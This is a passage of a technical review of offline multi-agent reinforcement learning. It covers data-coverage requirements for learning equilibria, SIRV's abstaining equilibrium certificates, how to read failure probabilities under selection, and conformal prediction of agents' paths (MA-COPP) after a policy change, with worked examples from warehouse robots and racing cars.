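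*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves a bound without the exponential factor for single-step zero-sum games. The bound is proportional to (η + η³)C/n, but C measures unilateral coverage of the penalised game's own equilibrium, so the circularity remains. The fast rate also disappears when the result is converted back to the original game. Halving the gap in the original game requires doubling η, which multiplies η³ by eight, and the bound must also fall by half. If C stays the same, this takes about 16 times as many records, whereas Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration needs four times as many. The 1/n rate is valuable mainly where closeness to the reference is itself a goal, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of training language models on human preferences.

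Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, state a 1/n rate for games with several steps. Their theorem has a side condition, which one can rearrange to

η + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any action. The right-hand side is at most 0.25. If the reference ever randomises between two actions, α is at most 0.5 and ln(1/α) is at least 0.69, so the condition fails. It can hold only if the reference always takes one fixed action in each state. The penalty then rules out every other action, and the learned policy is the reference itself. As published, the theorem therefore covers no case in which the algorithm learns anything new.

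Chen and Zhang's own result concerns single-step α-potential games, where one common function tracks every agent's gain from deviating with an error of at most α (a different quantity from the α above). For a team that shares one payoff, α is zero. The practical version of their algorithm has an error that shrinks as 1/n, plus a bias of mα that no amount of data removes. Every finite game fits the definition for a large enough α, but the bound may then be too loose to be informative. For example, if two players try to outguess each other for a payoff of 0 or 1, α is at least 1, so the bias is at least 2, while the true gap can never exceed 1.

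### Players with private information

In all these results, the players see the same state. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies single-step zero-sum games in which each player also knows something the other does not, such as how much it values an item at auction. A player's policy may use only the shared information and that player's private information.

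Private information changes the equilibrium and therefore the data that a learner needs. Liu and colleagues construct a game with K private types per player in which the coverage constant is 4K, compared with 4K² if both players could see everything. With a different log, the constant can be larger under private information.

The algorithm estimates the payoffs and how often each combination of types occurs, lowers the payoff estimates by a margin, and solves the resulting game. With probability at least 1 − δ, player one's floor falls short of the best achievable floor by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem's constants are explicit, so one can calculate how many records are needed to keep the shortfall below a given level. Payoffs in this game lie between −1 and 1. With one public situation, three types and two actions per player, a coverage constant of 12 and δ = 5%, a shortfall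 of at most 0.1 takes about 94 million records.

This method keeps the original objective, but it requires a log that contains both players' private information. The operator of an auction platform may have such a log, but a warehouse operator does not if its competitors keep their robots' destinations secret.

### Why safety records lack the deviations that matter

Suppose the robots in a warehouse follow a rule that the one coming from the right goes first. The log then contains thousands of crossings where one robot goes and the other waits. To confirm that the rule is an equilibrium, a learner also needs records of one robot going out of turn while the other follows the rule. Operators try to prevent these runs because they end in collisions or near misses, and the more they prevent, the less data the log contains about what happens when a robot breaks the rule.

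If a robot goes out of turn in one of 10,000 recorded crossings, C\* is about 10,000 or more, and the data requirement grows in proportion. If an interlock always stops such a robot, the log has no record of the deviation, and the operator is in the same position as the learner in the two-game example.

With fixed payoffs, a single record of (a2, b1) would show which game the players are in. In a warehouse, collecting that record could involve a crash. An operator may be able to work out the missing payoffs from physics or a simulator instead, since we don't need an experiment to know that two robots cannot occupy the same spot. The guarantee then also depends on that knowledge being right.

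None of this is a problem for the warehouse operator as long as the other robots keep their recorded policies. The game then reduces to a decision problem for one agent, and a log that covers one good policy is enough. But if a competitor can adapt its robots to the new policy, for example by going first whenever the operator's robot is known to yield, the operator needs to know the results of responses that nobody has tried.

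## Equilibrium certificates from recorded play, with the option to abstain

If the log contains some records of every deviation, an operator can use it to bound how much an agent could gain by deviating. *Rank Without an Oracle*, by Wang, Cao and Tang, presents Selective Interaction-Rank Validation (SIRV), which does this for games in which every agent acts once. SIRV either abstains or returns a joint plan with a certificate, which is an upper bound on any one agent's gain from deviating.

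### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A plan in SIRV is a probability distribution q over joint actions. To carry it out, a coordinator draws a joint action and tells each agent its part, as a traffic light does. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. Each gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −100 if both go. A light that lets one of them through at random gives each driver 0.5 on average and never causes a crash. Roth (2017) uses this game in the lecture notes *NETS 412* to show that drivers who randomise independently cannot achieve the same result.

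The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the coordinator and always take one fixed action. The gap of a plan is the largest such gain, or zero if nobody gains:

gap(q) = max over i and b of [ average payoff of agent i if it always takes b and the others follow q − its average payoff if all follow q ]

This is the largest gain of any single agent, whereas the equilibrium gap in the first section was the sum of all agents' gains. If the agents' actions in q are independent, a plan with a gap of zero is a Nash equilibrium.

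SIRV's certificate does not limit what an agent could gain by waiting for its suggestion and then disobeying. Another of Roth's examples shows how such a gain can arise. Two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, −1 if one chooses A and the other B, and −1.1 if both choose C. If only one chooses C, both get 0. The coordinator picks AA, BB or CC with equal probability. Following the suggestions yields 0.3 on average and always playing A yields 0, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "C" knows that the other heard it too, and gains 1.1 by switching to A. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) credits coarse correlated equilibrium to Moulin and Vial (1978) and contrasts it with the stricter correlated equilibrium, in which following the suggestion is best even after hearing it.

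### Interaction rank

To predict the gain from a deviation, SIRV needs a model of the payoffs. The interaction rank of a payoff function is the largest number of agents whose actions combine in any one of its terms. Let a = 1 if a robot goes at a crossing and 0 if it waits, and suppose robot 1's payoff is

u₁ = 0.5 + 0.3a₁ − 0.4a₁a₂ − 0.4a₁a₃

This function has rank 2. If hitting two robots is no worse than hitting one, the formula needs another term, +0.4a₁a₂a₃, and the rank is 3. The earlier drone study used sums of one value per drone, which have rank 1 and so could not represent a crash between two drones that were each safe alone.

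Low-rank models need less data. Twenty robots with two actions each have about a million joint actions, but a rank-2 model needs only 211 coefficients for each robot's payoff. *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2024), which introduced interaction rank to offline learning, also proves that low-rank models are more robust to distribution shift. If there are eight agents and a new plan makes each agent's actions up to ten times as frequent as in the log, the squared error of an unrestricted model can grow by a factor of 10⁸. For a rank-2 model, the factor is at most about 20,000, leaving out a constant.

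In a simulation with 50 agents and pairwise payoffs, a rank-2 model led to a much smaller gap than an unrestricted one, and a rank-1 model did worst. Zhan and colleagues recommend the smallest rank that can represent the true payoffs. Their theorems assume that rank is known, but an operator has to find it from the log.

### Why ordinary held-out error misleads

The usual way to choose between models is to compare their errors on held-out records. These records show the agents' existing behavior, but the gap depends on what happens when one agent changes its policy.

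Suppose robot 1 went in 5% of the records and robot 2, independently, in half of them. A model predicts correctly except when both go, when it is off by 0.2. Both go in 2.5% of the records, so this mistake adds 0.2² × 0.025 = 0.001 to the average squared error. If robot 1 switches to always going, both go half the time, and the mistake adds 0.02. In general, if an agent took an action with probability p in the records, switching to always taking it multiplies the mistake's contribution by 1/p, which is 20 here.

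SIRV's experiments treat two models as equally good if their squared errors differ by at most 0.002. Ordinary validation with this tolerance would miss the mistake, even though it is ten times the tolerance after the switch. Refitting the model without the pair term helps little, because the single-robot terms absorb only part of the mistake and the remaining error still grows by a factor of (1 − p)/p, or 19.

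If p = 0, the log contains no information about the switch, and the non-identifiability result from the previous section applies.

### From the log to a plan or an abstention

SIRV works as follows:

1. Split the log at random into a training half and a calibration half.
2. On the training half, fit a payoff model of each rank, for example 1, 2 and 3. For each model, compute the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest predicted average payoff.
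3. Mix each equilibrium with the recorded behaviour to get a candidate plan. In the experiments, the coordinator draws from each half the time.
4. Build one common set of targets. It contains every candidate plan, and every version of it in which one agent always takes one fixed action. With three agents, two actions and three ranks, there are 3 × (1 + 6) = 21 targets.
5. On the calibration half, bound the average squared error of every model, for every agent, on every target. To do this, bound the error separately for each joint action, then average these bounds with the target's own probabilities.
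6. Abstain if any target uses a joint action that the recorded behaviour could never produce, or if any interval is wider than ±0.12.
7. Otherwise, give each model its worst upper bound as a score. Return the lowest rank whose score is within 0.002 of the best, with its plan.

The targets come from the training half alone, so testing them on the calibration half avoids the bias of choosing and testing on the same data. All the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the chosen model's worst error exceeds that of the best model by at most the tolerance plus the width of the widest score interval.

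Testing every model on the same targets prevents a model from scoring well only because its own plan is easy to predict. However, SIRV may then abstain because of a target from a plan it would not have chosen. In a test with five agents, SIRV returned a plan in 71% of runs, compared with 89% for a version that tested each model only on its own plan and deviations. The two versions' certificates were similar in size.

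### The certificate

The certificate for the plan q from model k is

C = predicted gap of q + max over i √(error bound on q) + max over i and b √(error bound on q with agent i switched to b)

The first term is the gap according to the model. It need not be zero, because mixing an equilibrium with recorded behaviour can give agents a reason to deviate. A gain is the payoff after deviating minus the payoff before, and the other two terms allow for the model's errors in these two payoffs. The square roots convert average squared errors into limits on the error in the average payoff.

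Suppose the predicted gap is 0.03 and the two error bounds are 0.005 and 0.015. The certificate is then 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.22, so no agent can gain more than 0.22 by committing to a fixed action.

The square roots also make the certificate shrink slowly. The table shows the two error terms together for a perfect model of a three-agent game without noise, at δ = 5%.

| Calibration records of each joint action | With Hoeffding bounds | With empirical Bernstein bounds |
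|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so halving its square root takes 16 times as many records. When the errors vary little, the empirical Bernstein margin shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, so halving its square root takes only about four times as many.

More data cannot remove the error that random payoffs add to the certificate, because the squared error includes the payoff's own variance even if the model predicts the average perfectly. With noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the two square roots add at least 0.12. Accidents have a much larger effect. If every joint action in a plan leads to a payoff of 0 in 10% of cases and 1 otherwise, the variance is 0.09, and the certificate cannot fall below 0.6. Estimating the average payoffs directly with importance weights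 would avoid this floor, because the noise averages out.

### How to read δ when a method can abstain

The theorem about the certificate states that

Pr( SIRV returns a plan and its true gap exceeds C ) ≤ δ

This is the probability of two things happening together. It does not limit the share of returned certificates that are wrong, for which the theorem gives only

Pr( true gap exceeds C, given that SIRV returns a plan ) ≤ δ / Pr( SIRV returns a plan )

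If SIRV returns a plan from one dataset in ten, a δ of 5% allows half of the returned certificates to be wrong. The same applies to the Seldonian safety tests, which count abstention as acceptable. If all of an operator's candidates are unsafe, a test with δ = 5% approves one at most 5% of the time, but every policy it approves is unsafe.

Errors can concentrate among the returned plans because SIRV uses the same calibration data to compute the bounds and to decide whether to abstain. If the large errors happen to be missing from that data, the intervals are narrower, so SIRV is more likely to return a plan and the bounds are more likely to be wrong.

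Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show a similar effect in *Inference conditional on selection*. They simulated several candidates, one of which was better than the rest, and selected the one with the highest noisy measurement. Their intervals were wide enough to cover all the candidates at once with 90% confidence. The selected candidate's interval contained its true value in 98.3% of datasets overall, but in only 81.1% of those where a worse candidate was selected. They therefore prefer guarantees that hold given the selection, but acknowledge that these can be so strict that the data rarely support any conclusion.

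A simple remedy for SIRV is to base the decision to abstain only on the number of records of each joint action. The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ for any given set of counts, so this decision would not favour datasets with wrong bounds. But the problem returns if an operator then rejects every certificate above 0.2.

### Results in three-player games

Wang, Cao and Tang generated 2,048 random games in each of five families. Each game had three players with two actions each, and the true payoffs had rank 1, 2 or 3. The logs had 20,000 to 320,000 records. In some logs, one player never took one of its actions, and SIRV abstained on all of these. It returned a plan in 91.7% of the other runs when it used empirical Bernstein bounds.

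When each player took its rarer action only 8 to 18% of the time, SIRV returned a plan in 41% of runs with 20,000 records, 84% with 80,000 and all runs with 320,000.

When the method returned a plan with both kinds of bound, the median certificate was 0.267 with empirical Bernstein, 42.5% lower than the 0.464 with Hoeffding. The method returned a plan 1.4 percentage points less often with empirical Bernstein. Payoffs before noise lay between 0.22 and 0.78, so no player could gain more than 0.56, and many of the Hoeffding certificates therefore ruled out very little.

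Even the tighter certificates were typically about three and a half times the true gap (the median ratio of true gap to certificate was 0.28). No run produced a certificate of 0.05 or less. The calculation behind the table above gives a certificate of about 0.07 even for a perfect model with the largest log, if all joint actions are equally common.

*Rank Without an Oracle* reports that no "covered" return, meaning one where all the error bounds held, exceeded its certificate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorem already rules out a violation when the bounds hold. The paper does not report how often the bounds failed.

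The researchers also tested whether SIRV chooses better plans than ordinary validation. They measured regret, the true gap of the chosen plan minus the smallest true gap among the candidates. When SIRV abstained, they used the plan chosen by ordinary validation. SIRV made no difference in games of rank 1 or 2 and reduced average regret by 0.005 in games of rank 3.

In a harder test, the true payoffs had rank 3, the models were limited to rank 1 or 2, and the noise varied between joint actions. SIRV lowered the average regret by 0.014 but did worse than ordinary validation in 26% of the games. In games where the two plans differed in both worst model error and true gap, the model with the lower worst error had the plan with the smaller true gap only about 58% of the time. A small prediction error is therefore a poor guide to which plan gives agents less reason to deviate. The median certificate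 in this test was 0.40.

### More players and thinner records

The experiments also included 384 congestion games, in which each player chooses one of two resources and gets a lower payoff the more crowded that resource is. There were 128 games each for three, five and eight players, with logs of 80,000 to 1.28 million records.

| Players | Plans returned | Median certificate | Returned with a certificate of at most 0.30 | Average regret, SIRV | Average regret, ordinary validation |
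|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 0.12 | 90% | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.17 | 57% | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 46% | 0.45 | 15% | 0.030 | 0.048 |

With eight players, the median certificate is 15 times the average regret. This ratio overstates how loose the certificates are, because a certificate has to cover the whole gap, while regret counts only the part that choosing a better candidate would have avoided. The comparison still shows that a plan can be close to the best available even when its certificate is too large to be useful.

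The next table gives the smallest tested log for which SIRV returned a plan at least 90% of the time and had a median certificate of at most 0.30.

| Players | Both actions equally common | Moderately uneven | Rarer action at 8 to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 320,000 | not reached |
| 8 | 1.28 million | not reached | not reached |

If eight players each take their rarer action 10% of the time, all eight do so together once in 100 million records. Even four particular players do so while the other four do not in only about 42 of the largest log's 640,000 calibration records.

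Choosing the model with the lowest estimated error on the common targets, without margins, gave an average regret of only 0.0002 with eight players. SIRV did worse mainly because it abstained in over half the runs and fell back on ordinary validation. An operator who needs a good plan but not a certificate would do better using the estimates without margins.

SIRV needs bounds for every joint action, so it must list them all even with a low-rank model. Eight players with two actions each have 256 joint actions, which took about three seconds to process, but eight players with ten actions each have 100 million. The method also assumes that the operator knows the probability of each joint action under the recorded behaviour. Estimating these probabilities would add an error that the proof does not cover. All the tests used simulated games.

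### What games with many steps would require

In a one-shot game, an agent can deviate only by switching to another action or a mixture of actions, so checking a short list of fixed actions covers every deviation. In a game with 100 states, an agent with two actions in each state has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies to deviate to. A deviation also changes which states the agents reach. SIRV uses exact probabilities for its targets, but in a longer game it would have to estimate them from recorded transitions and include the error in the certificate.

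*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2020) uses a doubly robust estimator to estimate the gain from deviating and proves bounds on its error. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) covers any number of players. Like Cui and Du's method for whole policies, its method bounds the gain by an optimistic value of the deviation minus a pessimistic value of the original policy. It keeps the functions in a class of possible value functions that roughly agree with the recorded rewards and transitions, then uses the highest value any of them gives as the optimistic value and the lowest as the pessimistic value.

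This bound requires the class to contain a good approximation of the value of every policy and every deviation. SIRV doesn't need this assumption because it measures its models' errors against recorded payoffs. A log has no returns for a policy that has never run, so we can't check that policy's value function as directly.

The method also requires much more data. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, a million combinations of value function and policy, and δ = 5%, the formula of Zhang and colleagues requires about 130 billion records to limit the typical error per step to 0.01. Over a discounted run, these errors can add up to 1. The method compares every policy with every deviation, and the researchers leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for coarse correlated equilibria.

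Low interaction rank helps here too, under a strong condition. Zhan and colleagues extend their method to games with many steps in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, apart from information that everyone shares. Collisions can therefore affect payoffs but not movement, which excludes settings where a robot has to stop because another is in its way. The log must also cover the states that each agent could reach. Under these conditions, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the rank instead of the number of agents, but for rank 2, halving the gap still takes 256 times as many records.

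Nguyen and Wellman (2026) do not provide a certificate in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it is generally infeasible to verify an equilibrium from a fixed dataset, which may cover only a small part of the game. Instead, they train several models of the game on the dataset and favour policies for which the models agree about both the policies and possible deviations from them. In a bargaining game with up to ten turns, using 500 to 2,000 recorded games, their method tended to find policies that left players less to gain by deviating than other offline methods did. But models trained on the same dataset can agree and all be wrong, and the method gives no probability for this error.

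## Predicting every car's path before one car changes its policy

An operator cannot work out where the agents will be from a limit on what an agent could gain by deviating. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) presents MA-COPP, a method for predicting the agents' paths when one or more of them, called ego agents, are about to change their policy. MA-COPP takes the first few steps of a run and predicts how all the agents will move from there, using only data recorded under the old policy. Its output is a prediction region, a set of possible futures that should contain the actual one in, say, 95% of runs. It builds this region with conformal prediction, a technique that uses the past errors of any predictor to construct a region with a known coverage rate.

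### Conformal prediction with 19 or 99 runs

Suppose an operator has a program that predicts the paths of all the cars on a track, and tests it on 19 recorded runs that were not used to train it. The operator scores each of these calibration runs by how far off the prediction was, and takes the largest score as a threshold. The prediction region for a new run contains every set of paths whose score would be no higher than that threshold.

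If the new run comes from the same source as the other 19, the 20 scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is therefore the highest of the 20 with a probability of 1/20, and only then does the actual future lie outside the region. With 99 calibration runs, the operator can use the 95th smallest score, because only five of the 100 possible ranks lie above it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof along these lines. For K calibration runs and a miscoverage rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

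⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 18 runs and α = 5%, this gives rank 19, which does not exist, so the region has to include every possible future.

The argument holds for any predictor and any distribution of its errors. A poor predictor has high scores, so its region is wide.

MA-COPP scores a whole run by dividing the prediction error at each step by the number of steps ahead and taking the largest result. Errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 after one, two and three steps become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 allows an error of 0.3 after one step and 3.6 after twelve. The error at each step combines the positions of all the agents, so the prediction region covers their paths jointly.

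Unlike the δ of the earlier sections, the 5% here is a share of runs, but it is an average over possible logs as well as new runs. Coverage for a particular log can therefore be below 95%. With 19 calibration runs, 13.5% of logs give a region that covers less than 90% of new runs, and with 99 runs this falls to 2.5%.

An operator can set a separate δ for the log by choosing a higher-ranked score. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses the 278th of 300 scores for 90% coverage with δ = 10%, instead of the 271st that the ordinary rule would use. MA-COPP does not raise the rank in this way.

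### What a new policy does to the scores

Suppose the ego car used to pull out to overtake in 10% of runs, and its new policy does so in 30%. Ten of the 99 calibration runs include an overtaking attempt, and these have the ten highest scores because overtaking is hard to predict. The 95th smallest score is then the sixth smallest of those ten. A new run with an overtaking attempt scores above it with probability 5/11, so under the new policy about 14% of runs fall outside the region, instead of 5%.

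The new run is no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, since it is more likely to have a high score. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* corrects for this by weighting each calibration score in proportion to how much more likely its run is under the new conditions than under the original ones. The threshold becomes the lowest score for which the runs scoring at or below it hold at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose unknown score is treated as infinite.

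In the example, a run with an overtaking attempt has weight 0.3/0.1 = 3, and any other run has weight 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The 99 recorded runs have a total weight of 99.2. If the new run will include an overtaking attempt, the total is 102.2, and the threshold has to be the highest of the ten overtaking scores. If it won't, the total is 100, and the second highest is enough.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration runs, so the coverage rate varies more from one log to another.

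### Exact weights from the ego agent's actions

The operator wants a region for positions, so the natural weight is the probability of the recorded positions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. A car can reach the same position by steering or by skidding, so computing these probabilities requires summing over all the actions that could have led there, which depends on the unknown dynamics. COPP, the single-agent method described in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), estimates the weights from data, and errors in the weights reduce the coverage rate.

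Kuipers and colleagues avoid this by first defining a joint region for all the agents' positions and the ego agents' actions. The dynamics and the other agents' fixed policies then cancel, as they did in the earlier importance weights, leaving the product, over the predicted steps, of the ego agents' new action probabilities divided by their old ones. The operator knows both policies, so the weight is exact. The method then drops the actions from the region, leaving only the positions. This cannot lower the coverage rate, because whenever the positions and actions lie in the joint region, the positions lie in the reduced one.

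The log must contain the ego agents' actions, but it does not need those of the other agents.

### One threshold for all futures

In the overtaking example, the threshold depended on whether the new run would include an overtaking attempt. In general, every possible future has its own weight and its own threshold, so an algorithm would have to check the futures one at a time. One threshold would be enough if only the mix of starting situations had changed, because the weight would then depend on what the operator has already observed. A change of policy affects what happens afterwards, which the operator has not yet observed.

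COPP checks a grid of values, which is feasible because it predicts a single number, such as a reward. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) also predicts a single number, the return over a long run. But the paths of three agents over 12 steps in two dimensions consist of 72 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10⁷² points, too many to check.

The threshold can only rise as the weight of the new run rises, so MA-COPP gives every future the largest weight that occurs in the exact region. The resulting region has a single threshold and contains the exact region. In the example, every future would get weight 3, and the threshold for all of them would be the highest of the ten overtaking scores. Only about 3% of runs would then fall outside, so the region is somewhat wider than necessary.

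The largest weight is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Use the training data to fit a predictor and a model of how the agents move.
2. Compute the score and the exact weight of each calibration run.
3. For a new situation, simulate a number of futures in the fitted model with the ego agents' new policy.
4. Keep the simulated futures whose scores are within their own thresholds.
5. Take the largest weight among them, compute the threshold for that weight, and return every future whose score is within it.

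A single simulated future with a high weight is enough to include every future in the exact region whose weight is the same or lower. This makes the search much easier than finding each of those futures separately.

### Results in the particle world and on the race track

In the first test, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The ego agent's old policy takes its preferred action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. The new policy has a bias, an extra probability of going down in any situation. Kuipers and colleagues used 1,600 starting situations for training, 800 for calibration and 800 for testing, with a target of 95%.

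Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the coverage target at a bias of only 0.1. MA-COPP met the target up to a bias of 0.2. Above that it also fell short, but by much less than the ordinary method, which lost up to 20% of its coverage. Up to 6.6% of MA-COPP's regions were unbounded, so they included every possible future. These regions count as successes even though they provide no information.

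The second test used F1TENTH, a racing simulator. The ego car's usual line leads it into two slower opponents, and a collision-avoidance algorithm steers it around them. The old policy takes a random action with probability 0.2, and the new policies do so with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. The table compares MA-COPP with two versions of ordinary conformal prediction. One is calibrated on runs of the old policy, and the other on runs of the new policy, data that an offline operator does not have.

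| Probability of a random action | Calibrated on the old policy | MA-COPP | Calibrated on the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.26% | 95.02% | 94.22% |
| 0.4 | 94.32% | 94.94% | 94.45% |
| 0.5 | 93.92% | 94.78% | 94.24% |
| 0.6 | 93.79% | 95.23% | 94.39% |
| 0.7 | 92.99% | 95.51% | 94.16% |

At the largest shift, MA-COPP covered 95.51% of the runs, compared with 92.99% for the uncorrected method. Calibrating on the new policy itself covered 94.16%, although in theory that method covers at least 95% on average, so its shortfall gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance. Ignoring the change of policy lowered coverage by only 1.2 percentage points compared with calibrating on the new policy. MA-COPP's coverage was 1.4 points higher than that method's, but its threshold was also about 6% higher, so part of its advantage comes from regions that are wider than they need to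 be.

The forecasts cover four time steps. If these are steps of the simulator, which runs at 100 hertz, they cover 0.04 seconds. A car at its top speed of 6 metres per second would travel 24 centimetres in that time, so even a very different policy could hardly change where the cars are. Kuipers and colleagues mention that larger shifts can lead to trivial guarantees, but they leave out those results.

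### Weights that the search misses

The coverage guarantee requires the true largest weight, but a search by simulation can only match or underestimate it. Kuipers and colleagues attribute the drop in coverage beyond a bias of 0.2 to this underestimation. In the particle world, simulating futures with the true dynamics instead of the fitted model made little difference. In F1TENTH they used only the true simulator, so that test does not show whether a fitted model would be good enough.

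The gap between the estimate and the true value can be very large. When a future has more than 5% of the total weight, its own threshold is infinite, so the exact region includes it whatever paths the cars take. Its weight also makes the threshold infinite for every other future. The region is bounded only if no possible future weighs more than one nineteenth of the combined weight of all the calibration runs.

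In the particle world with a bias of 0.1, the new policy goes down with probability 0.1225 in states where the old one preferred another action and went down with probability 0.025. The ratio is 4.9, and five such steps out of 12 give a weight of about 1,350. The researchers simulated 25 continuations of each starting situation. Even if all 20,000 of them served as calibration runs, the limit would be about 1,050. Futures with weights above the limit are possible from almost any situation, so using the true largest weight would make almost every region unbounded. Few of the reported regions were unbounded, so the search must have missed these futures in most cases. Missing them reduces coverage only slightly as long as they are rare, but the good results are then experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

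An operator can avoid the search by computing a ceiling on the weight from the two policies. In F1TENTH at the largest shift, if both policies draw random actions in the same way, a random action has a ratio of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the weight of a four-step future is at most 3.5⁴, or about 150. With this ceiling the theorem applies, and the region is bounded given at least about 2,850 independent calibration runs.

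The experiment used 1,270 starting situations for calibration. With only one continuation of each, a future with four random actions would have more than 10% of the total weight, and the regions would be unbounded. The reported thresholds are finite, so the researchers probably pooled the 25 continuations of each situation. A real log contains only one. Continuations from the same start are not independent, so they do not qualify as separate runs under the theorem. Cherenson and Panagou deal with a similar problem by combining the errors of all the robots in a mission into one score, so each mission counts once.

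### From a region to a limit on collisions

If no future in a valid region contains a collision, a collision can occur only if the actual future lies outside the region, and the chance of that is at most the miscoverage rate. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use this reasoning in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* to plan a robot's movements among agents it cannot control. They look for a plan that fulfils the robot's task for every path in the region. If the task is only to stay at least 0.8 metres from a pedestrian, and the region extends 0.78 metres around the predicted path, the robot has to stay at least 1.58 metres from that path. They assume that the other agents do not react to the robot. MA-COPP allows reactions as long as the rule that produces them stays the same.

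The region differs from one situation to the next, so the exact statement is about two things happening together:

Pr( the region excludes all collisions, and a collision occurs ) ≤ α

Like the certificates in the previous section, this guarantee does not limit how often collisions occur among the situations where the region rules them out.

The claim is weaker still for a single situation that the operator picks out. Suppose 90% of situations are easy, such as driving alone on a straight, and in these the region always contains the actual future. In the other 10%, where cars overtake in a bend, it does so only half the time. The average coverage rate is 95%, as promised. But when a car is about to overtake in a bend, the risk of a collision could still be as high as 50% even if the region contains none. The operator cannot learn from conformal prediction alone which situations are hard.

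The limit also applies to only one forecast, which covers a few steps in these experiments. Over 20 consecutive forecasts, limits of 5% each add up to 100%. Lowering α to 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration runs even if the policy stays the same, and about 150,000 with weights of up to 150.

*Conformal Policy Control* warns that selecting a policy by its prediction regions voids the coverage guarantee. Operators will be tempted to do this by computing regions for several candidate policies and choosing one whose region contains no collision. If the list of candidates is fixed, dividing α by the number of candidates restores the guarantee, as in the safety tests described earlier.

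The paper instead limits how far the new policy may depart from a safe old one by capping the ratio of new to old action probabilities at a value β. It starts with a cautious β and raises it as long as the average harm, estimated from the safe policy's data with an allowance for error, stays within the user's limit. The method is for a single agent, but a cap on the ratio would also help MA-COPP. With β = 1.5, no 12-step future could have a weight above about 130.

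### When the other drivers respond

MA-COPP's weights are valid only if the other drivers keep the policies they followed in the logged data. Two research groups have since replaced the weights with repeated calibration for settings where other agents respond to the ego agent.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) recalibrates the prediction region on new runs after each policy change, until the region stops changing. In a simulation with three agents that all planned around prediction regions, regions calibrated only once missed 40.4% of the actual positions, against a target of 10%. Spreading the same total number of runs over several rounds of calibration reduced the share to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when the predictor was also retrained. In a simulation with two agents, regions calibrated only once missed just 0.3% of positions, against a target of 15%, and the ego agent was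 so cautious that it sometimes got stuck.

This method's safety guarantee holds only once the process has settled. Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if small changes in the region lead to even smaller changes in behaviour. In the test with three agents, the regions started to change again when the researchers ran more rounds without retraining the predictor.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round. They assume a known limit on how strongly the others' paths can respond to the ego agent's plan. Let r be the radius of the region in use, q the radius that the latest runs would justify, and κ the most that the others' paths can shift for each unit of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is

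(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a test with six quadcopters, the first radius was a very cautious 8 metres. The runs justified a radius of 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. After several rounds, the radius was about 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, leaving out this allowance reduced the coverage rate to almost zero in the early rounds, against a target of 90%. With it, the region met the target throughout. The allowance mattered less for the quadcopters. No method had a collision there, probably because the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions.

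Unlike importance weighting, this approach does not need the old policy to be random. A single update uses only runs of the current policy, so an operator with a log of those runs could in principle make one change offline, though each later update needs new runs. However, the operator cannot confirm κ from the log, because it does not show how the other cars respond to a plan that nobody has tried. If they respond more strongly than assumed, the guarantee fails.

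Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach to teams whose robots all adjust their safety margins together, with a separate δ for the calibration data. They tested it on formations of three ground vehicles and three drones steering around obstacles, with 300 simulated missions for each of ten updates. In at least 90% of missions, the errors stayed within the margins for all three drones, and likewise for at least two of the three ground vehicles. When the researchers ignored how the new margins changed the robots' behaviour, coverage fell below the 90% target and more robots hit obstacles.

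## What corrupted data does to the guarantees

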